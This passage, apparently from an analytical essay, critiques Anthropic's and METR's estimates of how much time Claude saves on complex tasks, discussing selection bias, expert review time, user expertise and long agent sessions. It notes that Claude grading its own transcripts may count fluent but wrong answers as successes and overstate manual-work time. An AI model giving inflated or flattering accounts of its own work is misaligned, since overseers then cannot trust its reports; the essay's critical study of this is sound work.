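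Eleven minutes is little time to review over three hours' worth of work. Checking the software would take 53 minutes at the rate experts reviewed AI's work in OpenAI's GDPval tests. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that even Anthropic's non-technical employees would need half their work week to read everything their Claude agents produce.

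Users also choose which tasks to bring to Claude, and Anthropic acknowledges that its success rates will be too high if they avoid tasks they expect Claude to fail. This probably inflates the rates more for complex tasks, because the ones Claude handles badly are missing from the data. On METR's benchmark, which gives models a fixed set of software tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate falls to 50% on tasks that take people about two hours, well short of either of Anthropic's estimates.

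Having Claude judge its own success may also bias the estimates. Claude may rate a fluent but wrong answer as a success if the user thanks it and leaves, and such errors are probably harder to notice on complex tasks. Anthropic is also evaluating a product it sells, although it checked some of Claude's ratings against a human researcher's and released the aggregated data.

The estimated savings are much larger than those in experiments. The median conversation in the November study had an estimated saving of 84%, while savings were at most 56% in the randomised trials that Anthropic lists. The experiments mostly tested older models, which could explain part of the gap.

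METR (2026) tried the same kind of estimate on 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The estimated speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. In most of the 34 estimates METR checked, the AI judge's figure for how long the work would take by hand was higher than the staff's own. For one person, tasks that would not have been done without AI made up 47% of the estimated time in the sample. METR therefore treats the speedups as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity.

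### Experienced users

The people who bring complex tasks to Claude also differ from those who bring simple ones. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) used data from February 2026 to compare people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. The experienced users brought tasks that required more schooling, and their conversations succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. When the two groups were compared on the same narrow type of task, the gap was about 3 points.

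If experience itself improves results, the January comparison understates how much harder complex tasks are for Claude, because a larger share of the complex tasks came from people who were good at using it. However, the 3-point gap may arise because people who got poor results stopped using Claude. The gap is also an average over simple and complex tasks, so it doesn't show whether experience matters more on complex ones, as the prompting explanation predicts.

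Knowing the subject seems to matter more than time spent with Claude. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task and counted a success as verified only if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit approval. Among sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, novices reached verified success in 15%, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate expertise.

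Part of that gap may come from how expertise was rated. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make the user look like a novice. A higher success rate also does not necessarily mean more time saved, since in METR's first trial AI slowed developers most on the work they knew best.

The same study suggests that many sessions that don't fully succeed still produce something useful. Claude judged that people with at least intermediate expertise had achieved at least part of their aim in 91–92% of sessions, compared with 77% for novices. Assuming that a failed coding session means redoing everything by hand therefore seems too pessimistic, at least for people who know the subject. But the ratings don't measure how many hours of work remained after a partial success.

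### Long agent sessions

By June 2026, people were giving Claude much longer jobs. In *Cadences*, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds in Anthropic's chat and office tools, but only one prompt in Claude Code. When someone gives an agent a single instruction and reviews the result an hour later, the transcript gives little evidence of how long the review took. Time estimates based on transcripts could therefore become less reliable as agents do more of the work.

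The June data also suggest that more valuable work still needs more human involvement. Anthropic matched work conversations in its chat and office tools to the occupations that usually do such tasks. In the best-paid third, users took 1.53 times as many turns as in the lowest-paid third, and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much per turn. Pay is only a rough guide to complexity, and more turns do not necessarily mean a smaller benefit. For example, if the better-paid work took twice as long by hand, using 1.53 times as many turns of similar length would still save a larger share of the time. *Cadences* has no new estimate of how speedup varies with complexity, so it doesn't settle whether the extra turns outweigh the extra time saved.
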